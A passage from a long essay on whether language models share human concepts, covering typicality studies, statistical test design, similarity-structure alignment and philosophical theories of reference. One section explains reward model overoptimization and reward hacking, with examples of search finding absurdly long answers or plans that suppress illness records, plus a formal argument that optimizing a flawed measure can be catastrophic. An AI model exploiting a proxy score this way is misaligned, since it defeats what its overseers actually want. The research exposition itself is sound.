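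*Metamorphosis* (Hampton, Estes and Simmons, 2007) describes stories that the psychologist Lance Rips used in a 1989 study. In one, a birdlike animal is exposed to toxic waste and comes to look and act like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has birdlike offspring. Participants rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. A model that classified purely by typicality would call it an insect.

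Researchers have given stories like these to language models. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model. An object's purpose affected the models' answers more than its material did, and its material more than its appearance. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) used stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle from an earlier psychology experiment. GPT-4 weighed the factors in these stories much as people do. GPT-3 did not, even when the researchers tried several versions of the task.

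These results count against the idea that language models classify things only by their described appearance. However, the models are several generations old, and some of the stories came from published papers that may have been in the training text. Researchers who repeat the tests with current models should use new animals and objects.

Researchers can also invent a substance and choose all its properties. Suppose a newly discovered metal is yellow and heavy and never tarnishes. Jewelers can't tell it from gold, but its atoms belong to a different element. A concept of gold based on appearance and use includes this metal, while one based on chemistry excludes it. (The Twin Earth thought experiment in philosophy, discussed later, has the same form.) The model can't have memorized a verdict on a metal the researcher has just made up. But people have no experience with such substances either,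 so their verdicts may be unsteady.

### What 500 matching answers show

Suppose that a researcher draws 500 items at random and the model agrees with people on every one. If the model's true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 items the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. Bringing it down to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 items without a single disagreement.

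The bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test items. Five hundred items from the fish market give a bound on Ben's disagreement rate at the fish market, where the true rate is zero. Rips points out that many psychological theories of concepts also depend on samples, since they explain how people classify a new item by its similarity to category members they have already encountered.

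The 500 items must also be independent. Ten questions about each of 50 animals are closer to 50 independent items than to 500 if a model that gets one question about an animal wrong tends to get all ten wrong. The bound could then be as high as 3/50, or 6%.

Errors in the human labels are a further problem. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that a rival concept differs from the human one on 1% of cases. A model with exactly the human concept will disagree with 4% of the labels. For a model with the rival concept, the rate is

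(0.99 × 0.04) + (0.01 × 0.96) = 0.0492, or 4.9%.

The table compares a random sample with a small set of items chosen because the two concepts differ on them.

| Expected disagreements with the labels | Human concept | Rival concept |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random items | 20 | 25 |
| 20 items on which the concepts differ | 1 | 19 |

Twenty well-chosen items are easily enough to tell the two models apart, but 500 random items are not, because chance alone moves either count up or down by four or five. About 3,000 random items would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only if the researcher knew the labels' error rate exactly. If that rate could be anything from 3% to 5%, no number of random items would be enough.

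Looking at the disagreements one by one also helps. If five of the 25 involve whales and dolphins and the other 20 have nothing in common, the researcher has probably found a rival. No disagreements at all would suggest that the model had memorized the labels.

### Why searching for the best outcome finds the exceptions

A disagreement rate of 0.01% sounds harmless. But suppose that a planning system scores plans by how healthy they will make people, and that one plan in 10,000 scores extremely well only because it stops illnesses from being recorded. A system that picked a plan at random would almost never choose a bad one. If it instead compares 100,000 plans and takes the highest score, the chance that at least one of the bad plans is among them is

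1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%.

If the bad plans outscore all the good ones, the system will almost certainly choose a bad plan. The ordinary rate of disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of how often a system that searches for high-scoring plans will go wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its preferences. In one experiment, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer that a small reward model scored highest.

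As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. The results fit the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement according to the large model, and α and β depend on the small model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model usually writes. When the best of n answers is chosen, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Improvement peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 answers per prompt, and the whole gain is gone at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, follows a slightly different curve but also rises and then falls.

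Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the large model's score mainly to the small model scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the small model may learn that length is good in itself. This rule works on ordinary answers, but a strong search for high-scoring answers will find absurdly long ones. Random errors in the small model's scores would make the search less effective, but under the researchers' assumptions they would not lower the large model's score. The small model seems to have learned something like a different concept of a good answer.

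The effect also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve for reinforcement learning also fit those results.

More human judgments help, but slowly. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

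√min(log M, K).

Once K reaches about log M, further search doesn't help and may do harm. The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would require a trillion. The slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve, since log M fit the data almost as well as √log M, and both fit far better than √M.

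Both studies used a model in place of human judges. The experiments therefore leave out any gap between the answers people prefer when asked and what they really want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. With real people, this gap would add to the problem.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mathematically models the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment and chooses whatever scores best on a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Because random behavior is safe (a robot with random controls just falls over), the danger comes from the agent's competence.

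The proof depends on strong assumptions, including that optimizing a measure unrelated to human wishes would leave people much worse off than they are now. The measure also has to stay fixed, so the result doesn't directly cover a system that asks people about unfamiliar plans and learns from their replies. Marklund and colleagues also show that, even with a fixed measure, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes.

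Researchers can use the same kind of search to find test items. A program can look for the cases that a model rates highest as examples of "healthy" or "a good answer", and researchers can then show those cases to people. This may uncover rival concepts that nobody had listed. It also tests the model on cases closer to those that a system optimizing for the goal would reach.

### When people disagree too

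People often don't give clear judgments about unusual cases, which makes it hard to say whether a model has made a mistake.

The October 2026 paper *Hey, guess what* compared models and people on typical and atypical events. When someone thanks their boss, for example, it is typical that they mean it and atypical that they are in tears. Three Americans rated how likely each of 4,708 such events was. The researchers compared the majority answer with those of 28 configurations, each pairing one of ten models with a way of getting its answer. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning had a kappa above 0.4 on both kinds of event (0.43 for typical, 0.51 for atypical).

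The models could still have been right most of the time despite these low figures. The researchers calculated kappa separately for each kind of event, and kappa is hard to raise when nearly all the answers are the same. For typical events, a kappa of 0.43 would mean about 72% agreement if people and the model each called half of the events likely, but about 90% agreement if each called 90% of them likely. With only three raters per event, the noise ceiling may also be low.

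The models' answers to reworded questions are stronger evidence of a weakness. When the researchers asked about the same events again in a short conversation about a named person, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same answer more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event.

The study also shows why test designers shouldn't trust their own sense of what is unusual. Only 36% of the newly written pairs were ones where most raters called the typical event likely and the atypical one unlikely. This is partly because the writers were told to make the atypical events less typical, and a less typical event can still be likely.

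Human disagreement is clearer in the transformation studies. When Hampton and colleagues gave stories like Rips's to 32 students, the students rated the mutated animals from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind), with averages of 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. Twelve students consistently said that the animals had changed kind and the other 20 said that they hadn't, so the 4.8 reflects disagreement between students rather than uncertainty.

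The results shifted in a second experiment, where different students answered questions about either typicality or membership, but not both. Of the 32 who judged membership, only 8 consistently treated the animals as having a fixed kind that a mutation can't change. The first group may have separated typicality from membership partly because they had to answer both questions about every animal. A model that gave the same answers in both experiments could therefore agree with most people in one and disagree with most people in the other.

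Not all unusual cases are this hard. Informed people agree on how to classify a whale even though it is shaped like a fish, but people who know all the facts in the mutated bird story still disagree. A good test should include as many cases like the whale as possible. For cases like the bird, researchers have several options, each suited to a different kind of disagreement.

*Expert judgment* works when people disagree because some lack knowledge, and those people would accept an expert's correction. The modest Ben would defer to a zoologist about whales. But people disagree about the mutated bird because they differ on whether the everyday word "bird" depends on ancestry or present form, and a zoologist can't settle that. Experts may also use a word in a special sense, as botanists do when they call a tomato a fruit.

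Discussion can help when people have noticed different things. In the explanations that Hampton and colleagues collected, some students pointed to the animal's new behavior and others to its offspring. After talking, they might weigh both and reach a more considered verdict, or they might just follow the most confident speaker. Researchers should therefore record each person's answer before and after the discussion and use several separate groups. If the groups reach different verdicts, discussion hasn't produced a single standard.

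*Reporting the spread* of judgments is the most accurate option when the disagreement persists, and the researcher can then test whether the model predicts that spread. However, a system that must treat the animal as one thing or the other still needs a way to choose.

Researchers can also declare a case undecided and leave it out of the accuracy score, so that they don't penalize a model for taking one of two reasonable positions. They can still use the case to check whether the model recognizes that people disagree, but the test has to allow that answer. In the version of Keil's task that JoVE describes, a child who calls the altered coffeepot a "coffee-feeder" has to choose one of the two original names, which hides the child's indecision.

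Leaving cases out is also the easiest remedy to abuse. If a researcher drops every item on which fewer than 90% of people agree, the remaining items may be too ordinary to rule out the rival concepts. Researchers should fix the cutoff before testing the model, then report how many items it removed and which rival concepts the remaining items can still rule out.

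## Can matching similarity structure settle what a concept refers to?

If a concept's relations to other concepts determined what it refers to, researchers wouldn't need to think of every rival concept. A model's concepts would then refer to the same things as people's, including things no test had covered, if they were related to one another in exactly the same way.

### Meaning as a place in a network

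According to *conceptual role semantics*, a concept gets its meaning from its role in a larger system of concepts. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) gives an early example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. "Mutton" doesn't cover living sheep or cooked pig because English has the words "sheep" and "pork" for those.

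Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this view to language models. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so people can't have learned the concept as a list of the things it refers to. They know roughly that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery therefore has part of the concept. A model can learn these relations from text because people with such concepts wrote it.

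Piantadosi and Hill respond to a thought experiment by the linguists Bender and Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable, listens to two people on land and learns to imitate their messages. The octopus can use the word "coconut" correctly but couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both have meaning, though the first has no object to point at and the second has no possible referent. They treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role.

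Piantadosi and Hill give a good defense of the claim that a language model's words have some meaning, but they do much less to show what those words refer to. They say that having the right relations lets you determine the reference. Their example works for a person because a person can already recognize a letter and a payment. They don't explain how a system that recognizes nothing would get its first referent, and they accept that the octopus lacks part of the coconut's role, such as its appearance.

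Similarity is also only a small part of conceptual role. A similarity table can show that stamps are closely related to letters without showing that people attach stamps to letters. A perfect match in similarity structure is therefore weaker evidence of shared reference than a perfect match in role.

Fodor and Lepore object that if meaning depends on the whole system, two people who disagree about anything might share no concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky answer that people's concepts need only correspond. In their example, Joan knows that mushrooms grow from spores, while John thinks they grow from seeds. Joan's and John's concepts of mushrooms still correspond because the concepts have equivalent places in the two systems.

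### The permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that relations among words can't determine what the words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates the idea with three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. Here are two ways to interpret them.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
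|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | applies to Bolt and Powell | applies to Gatlin and Bolt |

All three sentences are true on both interpretations. On the shuffled one, for example, "Powell is Jamaican" is about Bolt, and "is Jamaican" applies to Bolt.

The trick works for any set of sentences. Let I be the usual interpretation and π any shuffling of the objects. The new interpretation assigns each name a to the object π(I(a)) and each predicate F to the shuffled set π(I(F)). Then

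I(a) ∈ I(F) exactly when π(I(a)) ∈ π(I(F)),

so "a is F" is true on one interpretation exactly when it is true on the other. The same goes for relations between objects, including "is more similar to", and for longer sentences built from these parts. Adding more sentences therefore never rules out the shuffled interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam even constructed an interpretation on which "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, while "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world.

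A natural objection is that cats, and not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", another sentence open to reinterpretation like the rest. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) answers that the words must actually stand in the right causal relations, and that it isn't enough for a sentence about causes to come out true. Most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, although some still defend newer versions of Putnam's argument. Putnam used the argument to conclude that an ideal theory of the world couldn't be false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* report that he had given up that conclusion by 2015.

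This still doesn't support a purely structural account, because Lewis agrees with Putnam that requiring a theory to be true isn't enough to fix what all its words refer to. Lewis thinks the world itself narrows the options, since some groups of things follow real divisions in nature and so are better candidates for reference. The class of silver things, for example, is a better candidate than a random collection of objects. This constraint could apply to a model's words as well as a person's. It would rule out absurd interpretations but do less to rule out plausible rivals. Ben's concept of a fish, which covers finned animals that swim by bending their bodies, isn't obviously much less natural than Ana's.

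### Gloves and boots

Putnam's shuffle changes what the predicates mean as well as the names. If "similar" has to keep its usual meaning, far fewer interpretations fit, but there may still be more than one. Suppose a researcher finds four concepts in a model and knows only how similar they are to one another:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.2 | 0.3 |
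| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | – |

The candidates are a left glove, a right glove, a left boot and a right boot. The gloves have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and the boots 0.8. A glove and a boot have a similarity of 0.3 if they are for the same side of the body and 0.2 if they aren't. There are 24 ways to assign the four concepts to the four things, and two of them fit perfectly:

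| Concept | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| A | left glove | right glove |
| B | right glove | left glove |
| C | left boot | right boot |
| D | right boot | left boot |

We can't decide between them by studying the table further or by adding words to it. If a model used "left" for right and "right" for left throughout, its row for "left glove" would still be identical to people's, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) would give a correlation of 1.

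The usual reply is that real similarity structures are too irregular for this to happen often. If a wristwatch, which most people wear on the left, is added with a similarity of 0.15 to the left glove and 0.10 to the right one, only one assignment still fits. A person's concepts have thousands of uneven relations like this. Goldstone and Rogosky quote the computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum, who claimed that if someone renamed everything in an enormous knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, people could work out the original names.

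*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) supports part of this reply with a proof about text in which someone has consistently swapped the symbols, as in a simple cipher. A model that knows the statistics of the original language can learn to predict such text, and the amount of text it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of distinct symbols. Roughly, each new symbol either gives information about the key (which symbol stands for which) or is about equally probable under all the keys that remain likely. When it is about equally probable, the model can predict well without identifying the correct key. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model distinguishes left from right.

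Irregularity also helps only people who already know a lot about one side of the match. The codebreaker knows the language, and Lenat and Feigenbaum's reader uses knowledge of the world. Someone can use the watch to tell which glove is which only if they know which wrist people wear watches on. In a mirror-image world, where people wore watches on the right wrist, the same table would fit the opposite assignment.

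### The shared word supplies the pairing

Standard tests can't answer the empirical question of how irregular real similarity structures are. In RSA, a researcher compares the human row for "dog" with the model's row for "dog" because the word is the same. Procrustes alignment and triplet scores also use shared words to pair concepts. These tests measure how alike two structures are after that pairing, so they don't show whether the structures alone would pair dog with dog.

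The usual significance test, which shuffles the concept names a few thousand times, doesn't fill this gap. Most random shuffles pair animals with tools, so the correct pairing easily beats them. Shuffles that only swap similar concepts are harder to beat. In the earlier invented ratings of a robin, penguin, bat and hammer, pairing people's penguin with the model's bat, and people's bat with the model's penguin, gives a correlation of 0.943, the same as the correct pairing.

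A researcher with two tables can check for near misses by swapping two concepts at a time in one table and recalculating the score. Testing every pair of 128 concepts takes 8,128 swaps. If a swap leaves the score unchanged or raises it, the structure doesn't favor the correct pairing of those two concepts.

### Matching without labels

In a harder test, the researcher removes the names from both tables, has a program find the pairing, and uses the names only afterwards to count the correct matches.

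Goldstone and Rogosky tried this with simulated concepts. They placed points at random on a plane, made a copy with slightly shifted points, and gave their program only the distances within each set. The program favored pairing two points if their distances to the other points were similar, and it gave more weight to points that it had already begun to pair. These are the shares of runs in which it matched every point correctly:

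| Points in each set | 0.3% noise | 0.6% noise | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 15 | 92% | 17% | less than one in a trillion |

With little noise, the larger set was easier to match because each point had more relations to identify it. The program could even distinguish two points that had the same list of distances to the others, as long as the whole arrangement wasn't symmetric. But doubling a very small amount of noise cut its success on 15 points from 92% to 17%, and people's similarity judgments surely differ by much more than that amount of noise.

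Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, used real data to build one embedding from word co-occurrence in text and another from object co-occurrence in photographs. They then sampled correct and incorrect pairings of the two and checked whether more accurate pairings gave a higher RSA correlation. The relationship was weak for 10 concepts (0.16) but grew to 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300.

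This shows that the information needed for matching is largely there. It doesn't show that a program could find the right pairing, because Roads and Love didn't search for it. The best-fitting pairing also isn't always the correct one, since some incorrect pairings scored higher in a test with 59 concepts. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the correlation by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin. People or programs had also labeled the objects in the photographs, so most of the image data already contained human categories. However, Roads and Love got fairly good alignment with a network that had learned from unlabeled pixels.

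*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes later work by Schnaus and colleagues, who did search for the pairing, matching vision models with language models without any paired examples. With ten classes, where they could check all 3.6 million pairings, their matching was up to 100% accurate. A classifier built this way labeled 51.1% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing.

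The most direct comparison of people and language models uses colors. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used ratings of how similar 93 colors looked to 426 people with typical color vision. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, identifying each color by a code like those used on web pages. A program then searched for the match between the colors in two sets of ratings that best preserved the similarities, starting from many different points and keeping the best fit. The table compares each source with people who have typical color vision.

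| Source of the similarities | RSA correlation | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| LAB, a standard model of color perception | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| RGB, amounts of red, green and blue light | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |

Guessing would match about one color. GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations, but GPT-4's structure is detailed enough to identify nearly every color, while LAB's identifies almost none. A structure with a correlation of 0.7 may therefore match people's in fine detail or only in outline. GPT-4's success also can't come just from comparing the numbers in the color codes, since the RGB model does that.

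GPT-4's training may have included images, so we can't conclude that text alone was enough. GPT-3.5 matched few colors correctly, but it tended to pair many of the others with similar colors, so its similarity structure was at least roughly right.

The most important result for reference is that color-blind people's similarity structure matched other people's on only 7 of 93 colors. Yet a color-blind driver who asks whether the light is red means the same color as everyone else. People can evidently refer to the same thing even when their similarity structures are too different to match, so a model's failure on this test is only weak evidence that its words refer to something else.

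### Do different models converge on one structure?

If the world has one irregular structure, systems that learn enough about it might all end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* explains, they propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because larger networks are better able to find representations that work for many, and because training favors simple solutions.

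They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose that every event in the world leaves its own distinct trace in both pictures and words. Then the *pointwise mutual information* of two events,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, is the same in both media. Networks that learn vectors whose dot products reproduce these values will have the same geometry, apart from a rotation.

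Xu and colleagues found that, among Llama 3 70B and 66 other open models, those that named more than 70% of things correctly from descriptions had similar structures, while those below 50% differed from one another. Models with structures closer to Llama 3 70B's tended to do better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

These models learned from overlapping collections of text, so they could share a structure that differs from people's. As described earlier, Llama's activations achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing on human similarity judgments. Xu and colleagues conclude that the convergence arises "without requiring real-world reference". If they are right, convergence can't be evidence that the models' words refer to anything.

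In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp accept that different systems share much structure but reject the Platonic explanation. Words for dragons have similar places in English and Portuguese, near the words for snakes and monsters, although there are no dragons for them to refer to. The mathematical argument for it also treats texts and images as observations of the world, which fantasy novels are not. Some of the shared structure may come from the methods, because many embedding programs process data in similar ways. Ramidi and Scharp think the main cause is that people's experiences of the world follow certain patterns, which people then reproduce in what they write, draw and photograph.

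The dragon example is a persuasive reason not to treat shared similarity structure as proof of reference, but the structure may still carry information about the world. The place of "wolf" in it probably reflects how people encounter wolves, and a structural account could allow for some words that refer to nothing.

### From correspondence to reference

If a program matched every concept in a model with the right human concept without using any labels, it would establish a correspondence between the two systems that the researchers hadn't built in. But Goldstone and Rogosky say that their own method "does not connect these concepts to the external world".

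The LessWrong essay *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* explains why a dictionary alone can't establish what words refer to. Someone who reads only English can learn almost nothing from an encyclopedia written in Linear A, an ancient script. A dictionary between the two would help, but only because the reader already knows what the English words refer to. A dictionary between two languages that nobody understood would leave both unexplained. Similarly, Cojocariu (2026) discusses five kinds of grounding in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, and only one of them, referential grounding, connects a representation directly to things in the world.

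People's concepts already refer to things, but it takes a further argument to show that a model's matching concepts refer to the same things. The three sentences about sprinters are also true if "Bolt", "Gatlin" and "Powell" stand for the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and "is Jamaican" means "is odd". Although the sprinters correspond perfectly to the numbers, "Bolt" doesn't refer to 3.

Defenders of structural accounts have a good partial answer, which is to accept that some link to the world is necessary but point out that a few links may be enough. If the researcher learns that concept A is the left glove, the other three matches follow from the table. In Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations with 15 noisy points, the program matched 31% of points on average. If giving it one correct pair had helped only with that pair, the average would have risen to at most 35.6%, but the actual gain was much larger.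 Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples to align their structure with a real one. A model that processes images could get such links from pictures.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* offers another answer, that the links already exist. The patterns in text resemble patterns in the world because the world caused them, through the people who wrote the text. This answer adds a causal connection to the structural match, so it works only if such an indirect connection is enough for reference, as some causal theories hold. The philosopher Gilbert Harman instead broadened conceptual role to include a concept's relations to things outside the mind. If he is right, conceptual role may well settle reference, but a table of similarities among concepts leaves out those relations to outside things.

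These answers make it plausible that once something else ties a few concepts to the world, similarity structure largely determines what the others refer to. They don't justify inferring reference from a similarity score alone, because each adds a connection that the score doesn't measure.

Even with those connections, two matching concepts can have different extensions. A program comparing Ana's and Ben's concepts of everything at the market would correctly pair her "fish" with his. Goldstone and Rogosky would count the two as corresponding, as they do Joan's and John's concepts of a mushroom. This tolerance makes correspondence useful for translating between people who disagree. But Ana and Ben disagree about which animals are fish, and their concepts would match whether or not Ben's included whales.

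## Can a word's history of use settle what a model refers to?

Similarity among concepts can't settle what they refer to without some connection to the world, and the history of words may provide one. According to *externalism* about reference, what a speaker's word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how other people use it. Language models are trained on text written by people whose words already refer to things. If externalism is right, a model's words might refer to the same things even if the model has little information about them.

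### How a name reaches its bearer

An older theory held that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, contains the best-known case against this theory. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt really found the proof and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. By the older theory, people who know only this about Gödel have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. Real misconceptions work the same way. Kripke had often heard people credit Einstein with inventing the atomic bomb, but they were still talking about Einstein.

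Descriptions can also be too vague to single anyone out. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is a physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, and still refer to Feynman. Kripke explains this with a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and mention him to friends, who mention him to others. A speaker far along the chain still refers to that person, even after forgetting where the name came from.

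### Perfect agreement, different reference

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) makes a similar argument about words like "water" and "elm". He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers and seas contain a different liquid, with a complicated chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. The liquid looks and behaves like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry, so an Earth man named Oscar could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water" as his double on Twin Earth, even though Oscar's word referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

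Putnam's reason is that people explain such words by pointing to samples. "This is water" means roughly that water is whatever is the same liquid as this, and discovering what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of research.

If a researcher could test both Oscars, their similarity tables would correlate at 1 and their typicality ratings and property lists would be identical. Testing unusual cases wouldn't distinguish them either. Asking Ana and Ben about a whale shows that their concepts of fish differ, because they give different answers. But both Oscars would call a glass of XYZ "water", and only Oscar's double would be right.

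A model that learned from Earth's text is unlikely to face the Twin Earth problem, but Putnam's elm example is closer to its situation. Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that he has exactly the same concept of both. His word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on other people who can recognize them. Putnam calls this the "division of linguistic labor". It also lets people buy gold rings without knowing how to test for gold. Some words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts in this way.

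Suppose someone shows Putnam 50 elms and 50 beeches and asks which are elms. If he guesses, he will agree with a botanist on about 50 of the 100 trees, for a kappa of about 0. His word "elm" still refers to the same trees as the botanist's, which is why his wrong answers are wrong. If his "elm" meant "elm or beech", he would be right when he called a beech an elm. Similarly, a researcher who marks a model's answer as a mistake is assuming that the model's word already refers to the same thing as the human word.

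### Does a model inherit the history?

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. They compare Luke, the student whose only information about Peano is false, with ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out the same sentence about Peano. Only Luke's word refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this difference to history, because Luke's word goes back through other speakers to Peano himself. Knowledge can't explain the difference, because Luke has no useful knowledge of Peano.

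Now suppose that a model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces it. The strings it learned from came from people who were using them to refer, and they have that history whether or not the model can discover it. This is a reply to the usual objection that a model receives only strings of symbols, and symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a language community in the relevant sense. They count chatbots' fairly normal conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

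*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes an argument by Koch for a similar conclusion, that models inherit reference for proper names and "paradigm terms". Paradigm terms are roughly words like "water" whose reference depends on standard samples.

However, a model learns from many communities at once. "Boot" can mean a car's luggage space in Britain, but in Canada it means footwear. In an earlier version of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make a model's reference quite indeterminate, though they point out that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

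Models can also influence how people use words. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of how a community's usage changes once people start reading what models write. If people began to use "healthy" as chatbots do, agreement between people and models would rise without any change in the models. Researchers who reuse a test over several years should therefore collect new human answers as well as new model answers.

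### Water or oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't generally explain its reference. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since Earth's speakers have never encountered XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has pointed to also contained oxygen, so the word's history links it to both.

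Bringing in experts doesn't easily solve this, because chemists near water are also near oxygen. Counting only their uses of "water" for pure samples doesn't easily solve it either, since chemists don't use the word for a single pure substance. Ostertag explains that a chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath will accept ordinary water, while one doing a study sensitive to isotopes (heavier and lighter versions of the same atoms) means something more exact. Selecting the right uses seems to require appealing to the beliefs and abilities that an account based on history alone was supposed to avoid.

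This is a good objection to the idea that history alone creates reference, but a weaker one to the idea that a model can borrow a word's reference. People rule out oxygen by how they use the word "water", for example by drinking water and refusing to call the gas in a cylinder "water", so the word already has its reference when it reaches a model. Luke likewise didn't have to decide whether "Peano" names a man or the man's beard, although both were present at every meeting with Peano. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could have the right intentions, or if borrowing a reference didn't require any, but he doubts that either condition holds.

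His example also suggests how history and judgment tests can work together. A model that describes water as a liquid that fish swim in, and oxygen as a gas dissolved in it, is evidently not using "water" for oxygen. Answers like these help rule out candidates that share the word's history. Other candidates, such as XYZ, fit all the answers, but the word's history rules them out.

### Can a model intend to use a word as others do?

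As Ostertag points out, Kripke thought that a causal chain isn't enough, and that anyone who receives a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. The same kind of intention separates the modest Ben, who defers to zoologists about "fish", from the stubborn Ben.

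Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding. Small children refer to things without being able to explain what a language community is, so an implicit tendency to conform to other people's usage should be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this tendency.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words a model produces have no meaning. One of their arguments is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could settle which one it means. The vector that enters the network is the same in both cases, but the vectors that later layers compute are different. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT in which the vectors for different senses of a word formed separate clusters.

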